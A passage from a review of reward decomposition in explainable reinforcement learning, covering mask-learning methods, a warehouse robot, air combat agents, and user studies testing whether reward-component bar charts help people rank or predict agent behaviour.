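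The orthogonality scores are hard to use because the paper describes both higher and lower scores as better. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, since Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a pill. The researchers say that this violates their assumption that rewards add up, but the rewards still add up. It instead violates the assumption that each reward has its own separate causes.

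The most informative test used a four-by-four grid with one monster and one treasure. The state contains six coordinates, two each for the agent, the monster and the treasure, so the correct masks are known. For example, the treasure mask should keep the agent's and treasure's coordinates and remove the monster's. The average deviation from the correct masks was 0.51 for Q-Mask and 1.91 for R-Mask, where values below 1 count as effective. On the Atari games, however, the researchers had judged R-Mask's masks to be clearer and more distinct. They attribute the difference to Atari's more complex images, which make Q-Mask harder to train. Even so, when the correct mask is unknown, a mask that looks convincing may be wrong.

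R-Mask's reward predictions had a similar weakness. For a move onto the treasure, it predicted 2.288 points for the treasure and −0.290 for the monster. The correct values are 2 and 0, but the errors almost cancel, so the total is 1.998. The other moves had similar offsets. When one action makes the episode longer, these offsets can make an RDX show a false gain in treasure and a false loss to the monster, as moving a constant reward from one component to another can.

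### A warehouse robot

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) applies decomposed Q-learning to a simulated robot that shares a warehouse with people. A conventional navigation system plans the route and steers. When an obstacle is nearby, the learning agent multiplies the planned speed by one of 12 factors between 0 and 1.4. The agent uses the drQ rule with neural networks, and its state consists of 17 numbers, including the distances to obstacles in 12 directions.

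The five reward components cover distance from obstacles, speed, progress towards the goal, direction of turning, and collisions. A collision subtracts 5,000 points, while the other components mostly range from −150 to 200.

Iucci drew bar charts of the components for all 12 speed factors and used the RDX and MSX to compare pairs of them. Excluding random exploratory actions, the robot took the action with the highest charted total 16% of the time early in training and 44% after training. A greedy agent would have done so every time, so the charts cannot show the values that the robot compared. They appear to show the immediate reward for each action.

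The figure of 44% does not measure how often the robot chose well, because an action with a lower immediate reward can lead to more reward later. The charts may also leave out the main safety concern, because immediate rewards include the collision penalty only at the moment of impact. In one example, the robot stopped when it was surrounded by obstacles, including a person. Stopping scored better than driving on at 0.7 times the planned speed on every component except collisions, where the two actions scored the same. Learned component values could have shown whether stopping made a later collision less likely.

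The new robot varied its speed more than an earlier version, which had been too cautious. But Iucci had also changed the available actions, the safety zones and the reward function, so the improvement cannot be credited to decomposition alone. The new robot still tended not to speed up when it was slow and the nearest obstacle was far away, a flaw Iucci traced to a specific part of the reward function. A method other than decomposition, which summarises the robot's most frequent actions in sentences, revealed this flaw.

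### Air combat and the limits of worked examples

Researchers have also applied reward decomposition to air combat. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023) groups an agent's rewards by meaning and presents two use cases for evaluating and debugging its behaviour. In *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024), Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues look for patterns in an agent's decisions across tactical situations. They conclude that their system identifies strengths and weaknesses in the agent's tactics.

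Developers can test a finding like this. If the weakness is real, an opponent that exploits it should win more often, and a suitable change to the reward should reduce the problem. MacGlashan and colleagues ran the second kind of test when they changed the weight of the falling penalty for their walking robot.

Without a test of this kind, a case study can show that developers can compute and interpret component values in a realistic task. It cannot show that the interpretation is correct, because the researchers select the scenes and already know how they built the agent. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions about the Atari games are subjective. Showing that the explanations are useful to anyone else requires experiments with people who did not build the agent.

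## Experiments with human participants

Several research teams have tested whether charts of component values, often called reward bars, help people who did not build the agent. The bars helped people describe an agent and rank its priorities, but there is little evidence that they helped anyone predict its next action.

### A strategy game with four kinds of explanation

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half the participants were engineering students, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

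The researchers built a small game of this kind in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The reward has six components, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly forts, so a full chart for the four possible attacks has 24 bars.

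The control group saw only the game and the score. The other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's action and, except in the control group, an explanation of it. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

The researchers scored these descriptions on four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent follows a consistent policy, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. Descriptions could also gain or lose a few points for finer details.

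People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (F(1,59) = 8.369, p = 0.005), but people who saw only one did not. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiment in more detail. Its statistics imply a gap of about 23 points between the group that saw both explanations and the control group, with a standard deviation of about 31 within the groups.

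The researchers also compared everyone who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, with everyone who had not. Those who had seen bars scored significantly higher (F(1,122) = 6.454, p = 0.0123), although this accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.0858).

Much of the benefit of the bars seems to come from the idea that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen bars. About half of all participants saw bars and the idea was worth 25 points, so it gave those who saw bars an average advantage of about 10 points. Their total advantage was roughly 14 points, if scores varied about as much in all groups. The tutorial had also come close to stating this idea, because it introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score.

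### An error that only the bars revealed

The trained agent never seemed to attack an ally if it had another choice, yet its component values for damage to allies were strongly negative, even for many attacks on enemies. Eight participants noticed that the agent predicted far more harm to its allies than it caused, and all eight had seen reward bars.

Anderson and colleagues traced this to the agent's decomposed Sarsa rule, whose component values still reflected the random attacks on allies that the agent had made during training. The agent's explanations are a real example of the misleading drSARSA explanations that Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned about.

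If the bars made no difference, the probability that all eight people who mentioned the problem would come from the half who saw bars is about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the researchers picked out this observation after reading the answers. Only about one in eight of the people who saw bars mentioned the problem.

Those eight participants were right about the agent's values, which it used to choose its targets. But anyone who read the same bars as a forecast would have expected attacks on allies that did not happen.

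### Predicting the next action

Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision. Otherwise, they could have read the answer off a greedy agent's chart. The test therefore measured whether participants had learned something from earlier charts that they could apply to a new situation.

Participants' accuracy did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group, and it depended more on the situation than on the explanation. On four decisions, at least 75% of the control group was right without any explanation. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On one of these two, everyone in the group that saw only reward bars was wrong.

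The bars may have helped participants at the three decisions that involved an enemy tank. The agent ignored such tanks unless no other enemy was left, which is consistent with its reward function because none of the six components refers to tanks. Both groups that saw bars predicted these decisions more accurately than the two groups that didn't. At one of them, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of the tank threatening an ally. Only 19 people predicted this, 68% of whom had seen bars. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

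At three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. In one, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while participants with both explanations tried to combine several factors from the maps and bars and reached the wrong answer. They also took longer than the separate effects of bars and maps would suggest, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

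In the journal article, many participants who had seen the reward bars predicted an action by imagining its chart, for example by working out which target would bring the largest rewards for damage and destruction. The group with only reward bars referred to the current game state significantly less often than the other groups. This may have made their predictions worse in some situations, because the chart for the new decision did not exist yet and the game state was their only new information.

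Participants who saw bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (t(90) = 2.733, p = 0.007). Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues trained several agents with different reward functions in the same environment and asked participants to work out each agent's priorities. For every pair of reward components, participants chose the one the agent prioritised or answered that the agent was indifferent.

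One environment was a simulated highway, where a car could earn rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. The "Good Citizen" car, for example, earned 8 points for the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. The other environment was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with three agents that favoured normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts. After exclusions, the highway experiment had 127 participants and the Pac-Man experiment 159, all recruited online.

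The four conditions combined two factors. Participants saw either randomly sampled scenes or scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. They saw these scenes either as short videos without reward bars or as still images with reward bars. In the highway task, the bars covered every possible action, but in Pac-Man they covered only the action the agent chose.

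The researchers compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test. U counts how often a member of one group did better than a member of the other, over all possible pairs, so it also depends on how large the groups are.

| Comparison | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Bars with random scenes against videos of random scenes | U = 736, p = 0.014 | U = 1187, p < 0.001 |
| Bars with random scenes against videos of selected scenes | U = 791, p = 0.017 | U = 1176, p < 0.001 |
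| Bars with selected scenes against videos of random scenes | U = 532, p = 0.014 | U = 1286, p < 0.001 |
| Bars with selected scenes against videos of selected scenes | U = 571, p = 0.018 | U = 1332, p < 0.001 |
| Videos of selected scenes against videos of random scenes | No significant difference | U = 935, p = 0.002 |
| Bars with selected scenes against bars with random scenes | No significant difference | No significant difference |

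Participants with bars did better in every comparison between bars and videos. Selecting the scenes helped only participants without bars, and only in Pac-Man.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the selected scenes helped participants when two priorities were close. One highway car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants with bars and selected scenes ranked these two correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random scenes, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. For the Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, participants were correct 31% of the time with bars and selected scenes and 30% with videos of the same scenes. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so the bars did not help with this harder comparison.

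Participants' impressions did not reflect the gain in accuracy. On the highway, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all conditions. In Pac-Man, the average rating was 4.93 for videos of random scenes and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three conditions. Videos of selected scenes received about the same ratings as the bars, although participants who saw the bars ranked the priorities far more accurately.

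### What a correct ranking shows

The agents in this experiment used HRA, so their bars need not describe what the agent will do or collect.

In the earlier example with two exits, a participant who saw HRA's bars would say that the agent prioritises treasure over gold. That answer matches the reward function, but the agent never collects either. A person can therefore rank the rewards correctly and still be wrong about what the agent does.

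The agents in the highway environment did not fail in this way. Septon and colleagues checked that an HRA agent earned about as much reward there as an agent with an ordinary network, but this check did not test whether each component value matched the rewards the agent later received.

On the highway, the researchers took the correct order from the points in the reward function. A component with a larger reward tends to have taller bars, so participants could recover the order from the chart without knowing how the car drove. The result shows that people can infer a reward function's main priorities from a few charts. This could help an outside auditor, but a designer already knows the reward function.

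The reward function alone is not enough to infer a Pac-Man agent's priorities. A normal pill is worth only 1 point and a blue ghost at least 20, yet the agent trained on these unweighted rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many. So even a designer could learn something new from the bars. But the researchers had determined each agent's priorities by watching its games and looking at its Q-values, which the bars also show. Participants who read the chart correctly were therefore likely to agree with the researchers, even if the chart was misleading.

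A stricter test would compare participants' rankings with what the agents do when two rewards conflict. For example, the researchers could count how often a car leaves the right-hand lane to go faster. This count would not depend on the component values.

### Showing the consequences of another action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined reward bars with videos of the agent's behaviour. Their method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action once and then follow its normal policy for several steps. The video shows the resulting path as a red rectangle moving away from the real car, so viewers can compare the two outcomes.

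Two studies tested this with three highway cars whose reward values came from the previous experiment. As before, participants ranked each car's priorities. In the first, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, each for a different car. The table gives the average share of correct answers and satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study |
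|---|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

In both studies, participants who saw COViz and reward bars together did significantly better than those who saw either alone (p < 0.001), while the groups that saw only one did not differ significantly. Based on the first study's U statistic and group sizes, a randomly chosen participant who saw both would do better than one who saw only reward bars about 76% of the time, counting ties as half.

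The second study is weaker evidence because the combination always came last, when participants had already practised the task twice. The first study does not have this problem, and its results are almost the same.

Amitai and colleagues describe the rates for single explanations as better than random, but whether they are depends on which answers participants could choose. If participants could choose either of two rewards or answer that the car was indifferent, as in the earlier experiment, guessing would be right a third of the time, and the description would be correct. If they could choose only between the two rewards, guessing would be right half the time, and the 45% rate with reward bars would be no better than chance.

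The gain may have been larger in the COViz study than in the earlier experiment because participants saw both the values and the car's movements. In the earlier experiment, better scenes added little to the bars, but participants with bars saw only still images, so selecting the scenes changed which charts they saw without showing them how the agent behaved. Seeing the movements may have helped particularly because the cars again used HRA-style networks, whose component values can differ from what the car will actually do. The researchers did not test this explanation.

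In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, even though it was the most effective option, and 57% ranked COViz alone first. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the conditions in either study. In the first study, average satisfaction was highest with the summary videos, which led to the fewest correct answers.

### Which tasks suit reward bars

Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. Participants can find out which reward an agent prioritises by looking for the tallest bar in several charts. To predict an action in a new situation, they have to work out how the bars will change, which the old charts do not show. Describing an agent in general terms falls between these two tasks in difficulty, since people have to notice a pattern but not apply it. This order of difficulty fits the results, although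 no experiment has compared all three tasks with the same agent and participants.

An experiment that split rewards by time instead of by component suggests how much the labels on the bars matter. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents to pursue four goals in Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from each of four types of explanation.

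One explanation showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, without naming their sources. Participants identified the goal correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They reached 50.5% for the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards, but averaged about 30% for the other three. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the sign of the rewards. Participants did better with videos of the agent in a similar situation, at 53.0%.

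Bars labelled "dots" and "ghosts" would probably have made this task much easier because the labels almost name the goals. This is a real advantage of reward decomposition, but it also means that participants could score well on such a test just by reading the labels.

The 2025 experiment also supports the earlier findings about people's impressions. With the rewards split by time, participants were right in 36.9% of the answers they felt confident about and 32.6% of those they felt neutral about. Ratings of how well people understood the explanations did not predict their accuracy either, so developers will not find out whether a chart works by asking users whether they like it.

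Debugging requires another skill, and software engineers are closer to the intended users than students or online volunteers. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) gave 54 software engineers a dashboard for an agent that manages a web application. The agent can add or remove servers and change how much optional content the site displays, and its reward combines user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. The engineers answered eight questions, including which goal the agent was pursuing and which goal an alternative action would have served. They could use the dashboard while answering but did not see the reward function.

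The dashboard displays the component values in two charts. The first shows them directly. The second subtracts each component's lowest value among the available actions, which removes the amount the agent expects whichever action it takes. For example, if a server change alters the revenue component from 101 to 104, the second chart shows 0 and 3. The subtraction makes small differences visible and doesn't change the order of the totals, because each component loses the same amount for every action.

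Metzger and colleagues did not include a control group because they thought engineers without the dashboard could only guess. The strategy game experiment gives reason to doubt this, since its control group sometimes predicted the agent's actions best. The journal version, *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2024), divided 73 engineers into groups with and without the dashboard. This comparison still cannot isolate the effect of reward decomposition, because the dashboard also points out notable events, such as moments when the agent is uncertain.

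None of these experiments tested the MSX. A shorter explanation might have reduced the mental effort that the 24 bars in the strategy game required, or it might have left out the values that revealed the agent's error about its allies.

### No test with a policy-gradient agent

All the agents in these experiments chose among a few discrete actions by comparing action values. General searches for participant studies of reward decomposition found none with a policy-gradient or continuous-control agent. The searches did not target such agents, so such a study may exist.

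The existing results don't automatically apply to policy-gradient agents. In the earlier driving example, a participant who understood the chart perfectly would predict left and be wrong four times out of five. An experiment with a policy-gradient agent would therefore have to measure people's understanding of the chart separately from their understanding of the agent.

With continuous actions, researchers would also have to decide which alternatives to show. Amitai and colleagues warn that changing a single action often makes little difference in such tasks. They had a similar problem in the highway task when they selected scenes by the gap between action values, because the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two videos were almost identical. They suggest forcing a series of alternative actions instead. Researchers would then need new component values for the whole series,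 or the bars and the video would show different behaviour.
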